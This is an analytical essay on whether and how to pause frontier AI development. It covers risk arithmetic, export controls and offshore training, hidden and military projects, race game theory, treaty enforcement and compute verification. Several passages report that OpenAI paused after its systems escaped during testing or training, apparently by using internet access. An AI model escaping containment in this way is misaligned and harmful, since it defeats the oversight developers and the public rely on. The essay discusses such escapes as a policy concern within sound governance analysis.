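A small calculation shows what someone would need to know about the failures. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the catastrophe probability is 20% without a pause, 12% after a pause that holds and 25% after one that backfires. If b is the chance of backfiring, the overall probability with a pause is

12% × (1 − b) + 25% × b.

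Suppose the risk is 20% without a pause, 12% if a pause holds and 25% if it backfires. The pause then lowers the expected risk as long as b, the probability that it backfires, is less than 8/13, or about 62%. The 8 is the drop in percentage points if the pause holds, and the 13 is that drop plus the 5-point rise if it backfires. If backfiring would instead raise the risk to 40%, the rise is 20 points and the limit on b falls to 8/28, or about 29%.

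Under the first assumption, a pause can be worth trying even if it is more likely than not to backfire, but under the second it can be a mistake even if it would probably succeed. Only the ratio of loss to gain matters, so a modest pause isn't necessarily safer than an ambitious one. If the pause lasts a year and we also count the deaths during that year as equivalent to three-quarters of a percentage point of risk, the highest acceptable chance of backfiring drops to about 56% under the first assumption and 26% under the second.

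The failures on Bostrom's list affect this calculation differently. Rules that produce only paperwork might leave the risk at 20%, in which case the pause would waste time and money but not make a catastrophe more likely. If development moves to a reckless company, the risk could rise well above 20%.

The calculation doesn't cover a pause that never ends, because such a pause removes the risk of a launch entirely. Someone who only wants to prevent extinction by AI would count that as a success, but by Bostrom's measure it is close to the worst outcome, since people would live 40 more years on average instead of the 1,120 they could expect from a launch at 20% risk. If we ignore the years people live while they wait, the pause is worthwhile by that measure only if the chance of it becoming permanent is below about 9%.

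Small chances also add up. If each of the five groups of failures had an independent 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be 41%. That is acceptable if a typical failure raises the risk to 25%, but too high if it raises the risk to 40%. Showing that each failure is unlikely, or that many are possible, is therefore not enough to settle whether a pause is justified.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth" as advice

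Bostrom attaches many reservations to his advice to hurry towards AGI and slow down before deployment. A commenter on the online version of his paper expects people to drop the reservations and quote "swift to harbour" as a case for acceleration. Häggström already reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing. The wording makes this easy, because developers can act on the first half of the advice immediately, while the second half is only to "be prepared to possibly slow down" later.

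Hurrying could use up the lead that a front-runner needs to pause. If only the leader speeds up, its lead grows. If everyone speeds up, the gap between their systems may stay the same, but rivals take less time to cover it. If they all double their pace, a six-month lead shrinks to three months, which is less than the 3.6 months of the first burst of safety progress. A leader may also speed up its rivals, because a company that funds its speed by selling access to its newest systems gives others more to learn from.

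The late pause could depend on a government or a treaty instead of a lead, but hurrying AI development leaves less time to prepare either. If AGI is five years away and an enforceable American rule takes four to six years, the rule might be ready just in time. If acceleration brought AGI a year or two sooner, the rule would probably be too late.

Bostrom's own reasoning supports the second half of the slogan more than the first. He thinks the date of AGI depends mostly on technical difficulty and on investment driven by competition, so it may be hard to change by much. The length of the later pause may be up to a few company leaders or officials, and he expects a small change in it to matter more than an equally small change in the date of AGI. These people could follow the advice to go slowly at the end without hurrying at the start.

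AI companies would still have to recognise when to stop. In the late-pause model, everyone knows the day AGI is ready. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that AGI may arrive through a series of advances and releases rather than a single launch, but he thinks the main considerations would still apply. The trade-off between safety research and deaths from delay probably would. The timing of a short pause is less robust to this change, because a company that stops too early uses up its lead studying weaker systems, and one that stops too late has already put the dangerous system into use.

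OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests how difficult this could be. The company had a written definition of critical cyber capability, which is a much clearer threshold than AGI. It concluded on 7 August that Astra might meet the definition, but didn't announce that it did until 1 September.

Another difficulty is that the slogan assumes, as Bostrom's model does, that all the risk of catastrophe comes at launch. Researchers could then safely study a finished system for as long as they like. Yet both of OpenAI's pauses followed escapes during testing or training. If a system can do serious damage before release, some of the danger comes from building it, as Gan's model assumes, and a pause before deployment starts too late to prevent that part.

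The advice would be more useful if developers agreed in advance which results would make them stop. OpenAI has moved toward this by proposing shared thresholds, according to ai-today.org. At each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. One way to tell when a model has reached a threshold would be to measure how well it predicts text. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model, but the proposal doesn't specify where the threshold lies or what a developer would have to do to pass.

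## Would a one-country pause move the work elsewhere or into the military?

A one-country pause could push AI development abroad, into secret projects or into the armed forces. How much would move depends on how easily those projects could get chips, electricity and experienced staff, and on how long the secret ones could stay secret.

### Work that moves abroad

A paused American company might try to train its models in another country, or it might stop and lose customers, investors and researchers to foreign companies. A law can limit the move abroad because it can cover a company and its chips in any country. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, the main American cloud companies hold computing power equal to about 16 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly 80% of the world's advanced supply.

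But those companies rent their chips to others. If American developers stopped training, rental prices would probably fall, and a foreign developer could use American chips to speed up unless the pause also restricted cloud customers. Cloud providers don't publish how much Chinese companies already rent, and the same post estimates that it could be between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents.

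American limits on chip exports to China, which began in October 2022, show how quickly work can cross borders when a rule blocks it in one place. After the United States tightened the limits in April 2025, Chinese companies increasingly trained their models abroad, mainly in Southeast Asia, according to Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*, which cites the Financial Times. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips* reported that the two companies leased data centres in Singapore and Malaysia for their most advanced models. The data centres' operators were not Chinese, and rules written for shipping chips did not clearly cover renting them out.

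The amounts soon became large. Under a plan from March, ByteDance would deploy 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips, worth $2.5 billion, in Malaysia (w.media, *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia*, 2026). According to a New York Times analysis summarised in Faisal's *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (2026), companies with part-Chinese ownership or Chinese customers built at least 29 of the 85 large data centres it examined in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. American investors had put nearly $7.5 billion into such companies. Nscale, a British company, has about $3 billion in compute leasing deals with Chinese customers (AIAIAI.FYI, *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms*, 2026).

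### The chip rule of November 2026

In May 2026 BIS, the agency that runs American export controls, told exporters to seek licences for chips meant for companies headquartered in China (BIS, 2026). A rule in force since 19 November extends the controls to remote use (BIS, 2026). Suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

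"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (the measure export rules use for chips), or roughly 760 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), linked data centres count as one, and data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on.

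The first reported effects are delays. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to at least a year if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI missed a November date for its next flagship model, and the new rule could push the release into 2027. These expectations date from the rule's first week, and the people who hold them have an interest in how Washington views the rule.

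In July, Beijing let companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", according to The Star's *Why China is finally letting AI firms buy the Nvidia H200* (2026). This was an earlier sign that renting chips abroad had not fully replaced having them at home. Beijing had partly caused the bottleneck by holding back purchases to encourage Chinese chipmakers.

Timing may matter most for a pause. Training abroad began to rise within months of the April 2025 restrictions, but the rule against it took another 19 months. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) describes how companies, anticipating the rule, hurried to reserve capacity a week before it appeared. With a similar delay, a one-year pause would end before the government restricted training abroad.

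Once Chinese demand was in doubt, Asian data centres began approaching American customers instead, and the rent for an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7% from its end-of-October level. If a pause made American developers give up chips, data centres could turn to Chinese customers instead, and rents could fall.

Export controls are still an imperfect test of a pause. They never banned training, and Chinese companies had their own government's support when they moved it abroad. An American company that went abroad to avoid a pause would be breaking American law, and would probably still need American chips. The Chinese experience therefore probably overstates how much work paused companies would move. It is better evidence of how fast foreign rivals could use chips and data centres that American developers no longer needed.

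### Hidden projects

The minimum size of a hidden project depends on the legal limit on training compute. Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. About 760 H100s, the number at which the November rule begins to apply, could finish a run of that size in less than six weeks, running at 40% of their top speed. They would use about one megawatt, including cooling. A run a hundred times larger would need 76,000 chips and about 100 megawatts to finish in the same time.

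Smugglers have already moved chips in such numbers. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, cites a very uncertain estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips reached China in 2024 despite the export controls. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips that Chinese companies would need to come close to the largest American ones, but a secret project wouldn't have to match a whole industry. If all the smuggled chips had been H100s in one place, they could have performed 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about a month. However, many were older and slower, and they went to many buyers.

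More recent chips have also got through. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that a Chinese data centre had installed a rack of GB300s, which are among Nvidia's most powerful products.

Outsiders could easily miss a 100-megawatt project. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) note in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. They mapped more than 1,000 facilities and estimated the total at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. A 100-megawatt project would be about 0.4% of the Chinese total.

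A government checking companies at home has a much easier job, because it can inspect buildings, demand records and question employees. The AI Futures Project thinks that if the penalties are harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify how companies use their chips. Staff may be the hardest thing for a secret project to get. More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed the July letter asking for ways to slow down, so a company breaking a pause would have to recruit from a workforce where many people might report it. A hidden foreign project protected by its government is more plausible than a hidden commercial one at home.

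### Armed forces and national-security exemptions

If a pause law exempted military work, developers could continue it without hiding it from the government, and legislators often do exempt such work. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company runs them. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, an international treaty on human rights and AI, excludes national defence and lets its members exempt activities that protect national security. Neither imposes a pause, but both suggest that a pause law would also exempt military work unless someone fought the exemption.

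A pause could then make military work more attractive to AI companies. A company barred from training models for its customers would have spare chips and researchers, and a defence ministry could offer it money and a legal way to continue. The ministry would need secure data centres and staff with security clearances, which might limit the project's size at first. It would not need to recruit AI researchers if it could hire the company that employed them.

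AI companies in the US and China already have military or national security ties. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI for national security. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced special versions of its Claude models that refuse less often when handling classified material and were already in use at American security agencies. In China, Alibaba co-founded a laboratory with military links where researchers have worked on automating cyberattacks and simulating war games, according to Faisal. None of these ties arose in response to a pause, so they show that work could move into the military, but not how much more would move there because of a pause.

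Secrecy would make safety research harder. Outside researchers could not test a classified model, and a civilian regulator might have no right to see it. Other developers could not learn from its failures the way they could from the escapes that OpenAI made public in 2026. Such information can stay hidden for years. In 1979, for example, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign scientists could not establish the cause on site until the Soviet Union had collapsed.

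A military project might also be safer in some ways. Armed forces routinely keep dangerous work on networks with no connection to the internet, and both of OpenAI's escapes depended on internet access. Armed forces also guard their secrets better than companies do. The AI Futures Project considers American AI companies far from secure against foreign state spies. Military security could leave rivals less to steal, but it could also leave fewer people able to notice when something went wrong.

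### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Even if a pause moved no work, foreign developers would keep going. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long a follower would take to catch up with a leader that stops. The follower advances at speed *a* through its own research. It also closes a fixed share *δ* of the remaining gap each month by copying from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. If the gap is *G*, the follower's total speed is *a* + *δG*.

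At the moment the leader halts, the follower is moving as fast as before. But as the gap shrinks there is less left to copy, until only the follower's own research moves it forward. If the gap was G₀ when the leader stopped, the follower draws level after

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG₀/a) months.

If the leader is six months ahead and catching up takes 12 months, the follower closes 41% of the gap in the first three months, 69% by month six, and the rest by month 12.

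The 12 months is an input to this calculation. Gan took it from the AI Futures Project's judgment and worked out how much of the follower's progress must come from copying for that judgment to be right:

| Leader's present lead | Catch-up time after a halt | Share of the follower's progress that comes from copying |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 94% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 80% |
| 8 months | 12 months | 58% |

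In a fuller version, in which research speeds up as models improve, the share for a six-month lead is 81%. By the same arithmetic, if a follower six months behind could catch up in six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, none of its progress would be copied. If the lead is actually four months, a six-month catch-up implies that 58% of the follower's progress is copied. Deciding whether the United States could pause alone for six months or for a year therefore requires knowing how much Chinese laboratories depend on American ones.

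A leader can also slow down without stopping. In Gan's model, the leader stays ahead until the end of the takeoff period if it puts at least 0.85% of its compute into capability research. At 0.85%, it takes 47 months to reach that point and has almost no lead left. At 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

### Rules that lower the leader's risk and raise the world's

Gan then compared American-style pacing rules in a scenario where the follower keeps racing and learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed. The table shows the chance of a catastrophe anywhere and breaks it down by the country where it would start. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

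| What the leader does | Catastrophe starts with the leader | Catastrophe starts with the follower | Total | Total if the follower's danger continues after the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 67% | 13% | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves research compute to safety | 19% | 10% | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all compute to customers | 53% | 18% | 71% | 96% |
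| Fixes shares of 5% for capabilities and 25% for safety | 11% | 31% | 41% | 86% |
| Keeps to a monthly risk ceiling | 49% | 47% | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 51% | 36% | 87% | 97% |

Without the follower, the risk ceiling would lower the leader's chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the rule on older models would lower it to 68%. With the follower racing, both rules make the world less safe than no rule. They let the leader move quickly at first and slow it down late, when its models are most dangerous. The follower then has time to nearly catch up, and for many months there are two very dangerous systems instead of one. Fixed shares spread the delay more evenly.

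Both rules come from the AI Futures Project's proposals, under which the government would relax the ceiling if China sped up. But Gan's model has a fixed ceiling, and its follower races along a set path whatever the leader does.

A plain halt does much better, provided the compute goes into safety research. If it all goes to customers instead, as in the AI Futures Project's simplest option, a one-year pause lowers the total only from 80% to 71%.

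A rival also changes how slowly a country should go. If the leader devotes a fixed share of compute to capability research and leaves safety research at its usual level, the best share with no rival is 0.06%, which carries a 6% chance of catastrophe. With a follower racing, that share would let the follower overtake in less than 14 months. The best share that keeps the lead is 2.5%, which carries a 57% chance of catastrophe.

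In the main results, all danger ends when either country completes the takeoff period, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to stop dangerous projects elsewhere. The last column of the table shows what happens if the follower's danger continues until it finishes too. The 12-month pause then leaves a 94% chance of catastrophe instead of 29%. If the follower could adopt half of the leader's safety progress, the 94% would fall to 47%. A country that paused alone would then have good reason to publish its safety research while keeping its methods for building stronger models secret.

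Keeping those methods secret would also let the leader pause safely for longer. Halving the rate of copying raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and the longest safe pause then leaves an 18% chance of catastrophe in the main version of the model. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which is roughly what chip controls might do, raises the catch-up time only to 13.3 months and leaves a 24% chance of catastrophe. Gan did not account for what either measure would cost or how likely it is to work.

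### Would slowing the leader slow the follower?

The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. Racing ahead with poor security could let China steal the most dangerous systems almost as soon as American companies built them. The group thinks that if companies used a slowdown to improve their security, the American lead might even be larger by the time AI surpassed human abilities. China might also choose to regulate its own companies.

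Gan's model contains the same slowing effect. In the simple version with a six-month lead, the follower has slowed to a fifth of its original speed by the time it catches up. Worldwide risk still rises under some rules because a follower that has slowed down can get close to a leader that has slowed down more. The two analyses agree that copying matters, but they reach different conclusions because they differ on how fast China would advance on its own research, how careful it would be, and whether it would respond to American restraint.

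A short American pause would reveal little about how much a follower relies on copying the leader. Three months into a pause, a follower that relied on copying for 80% of its progress would have closed 41% of a six-month gap, and one that copied nothing would have closed 50%. Nobody measures AI capabilities well enough to be sure of that difference, and OpenAI's pauses lasted only weeks. The difference would be larger after six months (69% versus 100%), but by then the leader might have lost its lead.

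Blocking the copying itself would be a better test. American companies have been making it harder for others to train models on their models' answers, a technique called distillation. Chinese laboratories should slow down sharply soon after they lose access if copying supplies most of China's progress and distillation is the main way they copy, but hardly at all if they rely mostly on their own research.

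The evidence that less copying caused the delays is thin so far. One unnamed person told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for Z.AI's delay. In the same week, Z.AI released a smaller model that it says matches models three or four times its size because of a new design, which suggests that its own research is strong. The chip rule also came at the same time as the safeguards, so the delays cannot all be attributed to less copying.

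To separate the two causes, researchers could compare Chinese companies that lost overseas chips with those that mainly lost access to American models, and track both groups' results on new, unpublished tests for a year. They would also need to check for theft and for ideas spread through published papers, since blocking distillation stops neither. A government that slowed its own companies could test the best foreign models every month and loosen its limits if those models came close to its own companies' models. That would protect its lead, but each time it loosened the limits, it would lose some of the safety they were meant to provide.

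## Would rivals keep an agreement to pause?

If the leading country pauses alone, its pause can last only until its rival catches up. If the rival pauses too, the pause can last longer, and most of the benefit of a joint pause comes from that extra time. In Gan's model, a 12-month joint pause leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, only slightly lower than the 29% when the leader pauses alone. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the chance to 7%, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3%. These figures assume that both countries keep the agreement, although each might gain by secretly continuing development.

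### Two pictures of the race

Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by advancing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither advanced. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that the race may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

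In Carlsmith's example, a government believes the chance of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. The resulting game depends on how the government values the worlds in which people survive. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a world led by the government's own country is worth 100, and each country has an even chance of finishing first if both rush.

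Suppose that the government thinks a world led by its rival is worth 0 and a world that the two countries share is worth 50. It can then expect these results:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Own country holds back | 45 | 0 |
| Own country rushes | 50 | 25 |

Rushing is better in both columns. If the rival reasons the same way, both rush and get 25 each instead of the 45 each they could have had by pausing, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

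Now suppose that the government would find a rival-led world tolerable, at 40, and values a shared world at 70:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Own country holds back | 63 | 16 |
| Own country rushes | 50 | 33 |

A country still does better to rush if its rival rushes, but it now does better to hold back if its rival holds back, which makes the game a stag hunt. The extinction risks are the same in both tables. With Carlsmith's figures, the dilemma becomes a stag hunt once a country values a shared world at more than about 56% of the value of a world it leads.

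Cooperating in a stag hunt still requires trust. With the values in the stag-hunt table, a government should hold back only if it sees at least a 57% chance that its rival will do the same. Carlsmith therefore warns that expecting the other side to cheat can be self-fulfilling. He also describes cases that fit neither game. If a second reckless project adds enough danger, holding back may be best even when the rival rushes. And a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush whatever others do, and may not even want everyone to slow down.

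*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues against racing from the same assumptions that people use to argue for it: governments are rational, know what superintelligence could do, and care most about their own survival. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) explore which conditions favour restraint. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, then vary how bad a catastrophe would be, how much the winner gains, how far ahead the leader is, and how uncertain everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. If both countries consider a catastrophe bad enough, each pauses without needing to trust the other. If they consider it less bad, they may face a stag hunt or a plain race, or the leader may pause while the follower speeds up to take advantage. A plain race is most likely when the two countries are almost level.

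The outcome in this model depends on how governments perceive the danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, and cite open letters by researchers and polls of the public, among other evidence. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised some of those letters. Polls are also weak evidence of what a government would do in a crisis, particularly in China. Chan (2026) testified to the US Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to boost a wide range of industries and are not aiming for AGI. If that is right, Beijing would give up less by forgoing superintelligence than these models assume, but it may also see less reason to fear the technology.

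### Why shared danger may not slow a race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, even a large danger won't frighten both sides into stopping, because the loser would suffer the catastrophe too.

Suppose that a country could deploy AGI at a cost of 10, with a 50% chance that it turns out safe. If it does, the country wins a prize worth V and its rival gets nothing. If it doesn't, each country loses 100. Deploying first is then worth

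0.5 × V − 50 − 10.

If the country waits and its rival deploys, the country gets no prize but faces the same danger, so waiting is worth −50. The −50 appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so deploying first is better whenever V is more than 20. This would still be true if the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000 or a million.

If a country could count on its rival not to deploy, it would compare the gamble with zero instead, and would deploy only if V were more than 120. When the prize V is between 20 and 120, a range Tan calls the "suicide region", both countries race to deploy even though each expects to end up worse off than if neither did. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, the region runs from 20 to 1,020, so a greater danger makes the race more irrational but doesn't slow it.

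The incentive is stronger still if each side believes it is the more careful one. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium" and gives the example of Elon Musk founding the AI company xAI as a corrective to rivals. With Carlsmith's 50% and 60% risks and a loss of 100 from catastrophe, the premium is 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment. The country would then deploy even an AI worth nothing to stop its rival from deploying first.

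All of this depends on the assumption that somebody will deploy. Tan compares going first only with letting the rival go first, which corresponds to the "rival rushes" column in the tables above, and leaves out the column in which the rival holds back. Tan defends the omission by saying that the race has already begun, and contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which countries choose before the race begins and can settle on restraint. Tan's result therefore shows why a government that expects its rival to rush won't stop merely because it becomes convinced that the danger is enormous, but it doesn't refute the stag hunt.

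Tan thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the prize for winning, and suggests guaranteeing the loser a share of it. In the example, a share of about 45% would make both sides as careful as a planner who counted the losses of both. If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000, the share would have to be 49.5%. Inspections also help, but mainly early on, when they can show that a rival is years away. Near the end, they might instead reveal that the rival is about to finish and prompt a last dash to finish first. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with a shared prize.

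### How much monitoring would deter a cheat?

Gan's treaty model in *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes the less hopeful case, in which the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma and neither country would keep to a pause without some way of catching the other cheating. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other never responds, and 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the other advances.

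If inspectors discover a secret programme before the follower has caught up with the paused leader, the leader restarts its own programme, and the follower's payoff is 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery in time reaches 32%, because 68% of 3.2 plus 32% of 1.0 is about 2.5, the payoff from keeping the agreement. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, so even an inspection system that would need 31 months on average to discover a secret programme has a 32% chance of discovering it in time.

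Deterrence therefore requires a minimum amount of monitoring, but the countries will pay for only so much. Each gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so neither will spend more than that on inspections. At the price Gan assumes, this pays for a system that discovers cheating in 18 months on average.

At first there is plenty of room between 31 months and 18. But both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up sooner, and inspectors have to be faster:

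| Months into the pause | Time a secret programme needs to catch up | Average time to discovery needed for deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months |

After 18.9 months, deterring cheating requires discovering it in less than 18 months on average. The two countries could still monitor each other that well, but doing so would cost more than the agreement is worth to either of them. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to month 31.8, almost the end of the 36-month pause in Gan's example, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from ever beginning.

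Deterring a cheat is also much easier than stopping one. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats still has a 68% chance of getting away with it. Reducing that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would require discovering the cheating in about five months on average, and would cost more than three times what each country gains from cooperating. The minimum deters cheating only if both governments weigh their options as the model assumes. A leader who overestimated the chance of success, or who valued victory more than Gan assumes, would cheat.

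### How fragile the agreement is

Gan says that no evidence guides the values countries place on survival and control, and presents the dates as illustrations. Small changes to the inputs move them a long way:

| Change to the main example | When both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | Until month 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research, and inspectors verify it | Until month 25.5 |
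| Restarting a paused programme takes two months | Until month 10.9 |
| The leader would win 60% of control in an open race, instead of half | Until month 2.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
| Catastrophe risks come from Gan's own simulation of the race | Only from month 6.1 to month 10.4 |

The last row is the most troubling because it shows that an extremely dangerous race makes an agreement more valuable but also weakens the threat that enforces it. In Gan's simulation, a race from the start carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, compared with 40% for an open race in the main example. At 80%, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. The threat would become believable only after six months of safety research had made racing less dangerous.

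Gan also favours the cheat by assuming that passing the paused leader is a decisive victory in itself. But in the simulation, even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the leader still reaches the end of the takeoff period first, in month 39.6. The follower therefore has little reason to cheat if only finishing first matters, but much more if a temporary lead is enough, perhaps because it allows a crippling cyberattack. Negotiators would need to know whether a temporary lead is enough more than they would need a precise estimate of monitoring costs.

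Even an agreement that both countries keep may not make the world much safer. The 7% risk after a 24-month joint pause again assumes that all danger ends when the first country finishes, and without that assumption the risk is 79%. A pause of fixed length therefore needs a plan for what both countries do afterwards. The two most detailed proposals handle this very differently.

### Two draft agreements

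In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project imagines that the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes its design in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, and they locate existing chips and move them to licensed data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. Companies keep training models there, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time. During the pause, expert-level AIs do most of the research on making superintelligence safe.

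The scenario suggests that China might agree because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. The plan also offers something close to Tan's shared prize, since everyone in the world could use the resulting AI.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would stop AI development much earlier and for much longer. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would run it. Countries that stayed out would face sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would give up the American lead and useful AI capabilities, risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors, and open some paths to authoritarian control.

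| | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Continues in audited data centres, under a rising ceiling | Nothing above 10<sup>24</sup> operations; approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Length | A five-year pause within a deal of about eleven years | Until superintelligence can be built safely, possibly decades |
| Research | Companies publish their training methods | The law forbids research that leads towards superintelligence |
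| New chips | Both countries keep building data centres | Authorities track every new AI chip and monitor its use |

MIRI explains its limits on training computation in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. It would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained it, and by then it may be too late. Inspectors can, however, estimate computation in advance. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations costs around a million dollars. Under the agreement, developers could also keep improving existing models with up to 10<sup>23</sup> operations of further training.

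MIRI admits that nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, and calls its limit a gamble. The gamble gets riskier as algorithms improve. By one estimate that MIRI cites, the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, if the agreement took effect in two years, a training run at the limit could produce the same capability as a run nine times larger today. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to slow this progress, but enforcing them would require policing research as well as hardware.

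According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Plan A would require companies to publish the architectures and training methods they use in their frontier data centres, partly to speed up safety research. Publication would help each country check the other, and it resembles the equal safety research that prolongs cooperation in Gan's model. It would also give hidden projects the latest methods. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers will probably discover an algorithm so efficient that a dangerous system could run on modest hardware, and that controlling large data centres would then achieve little. Another replied that secrecy would not solve this either. If both governments knew of such an algorithm, each could use it without the other's knowledge.

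The longer an agreement has to last, the more chances it has to fail. Alexander notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons held for a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports that one of the plan's authors estimates about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would collapse or seriously degrade within ten years. If the risk is constant over time, the chance is 29% over five years and 75% over twenty. The same post gives a well-executed Plan A a 95% chance of leading to a great future, compared with 50% for ten years of crude limits on computation and 20% for no slowdown. But the 95% applies only if the deal follows the scenario, and by the first estimate the chance of that is at most about 50%.

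These figures favour Plan A's shorter schedule, but they don't account for the AI capabilities and chips countries would have when a deal collapsed. If MIRI's agreement failed, countries would resume from roughly today's capabilities. If Plan A failed during its pause, the United States and China would already have AIs able to do the work of top researchers, and far more chips to run them on. The AI Futures Project proposes an unusual safeguard. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its new ones in Canada. Neither country could defend its data centres there, so each would destroy its own equipment if the deal broke down. An American president seems unlikely to agree to this, and without it Plan A's growing stock of chips would make a breakdown more dangerous.

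### What inspectors can check

The simplest task, described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), is for inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. This requires no new technology, so inspectors could start as soon as they were allowed in. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists other things that countries can verify now or soon, including how much computing power a developer has and how it divides that power between training models and running them.

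Proving that a data centre is running only approved models is harder when its owner might be trying to deceive the inspectors. One of the two main methods engineers are working on limits the speed of the connections between racks of chips. Answers to customers are small, but the chips in a large training run constantly exchange huge updates. At 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update for a model with a trillion parameters would take more than a day.

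The other method is to record the data that enters and leaves each rack, then repeat a random sample of the work on a separate computer to see whether the approved model gives the same results. The sample can be small. If inspectors repeat one record in a thousand, and a secret training run needs 10,000 false records, they have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of missing them all. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which the recorded evidence would tie each calculation to a particular machine and time.

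None of this is ready for a treaty. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot of the recording method on one rack of Nvidia chips. Alexander, who has recommended grants for such work, expects the technology for Plan A to take one to two years. A pause that began before then would have to rely on cruder measures, such as shutting down the largest sites and checking that they stay off.

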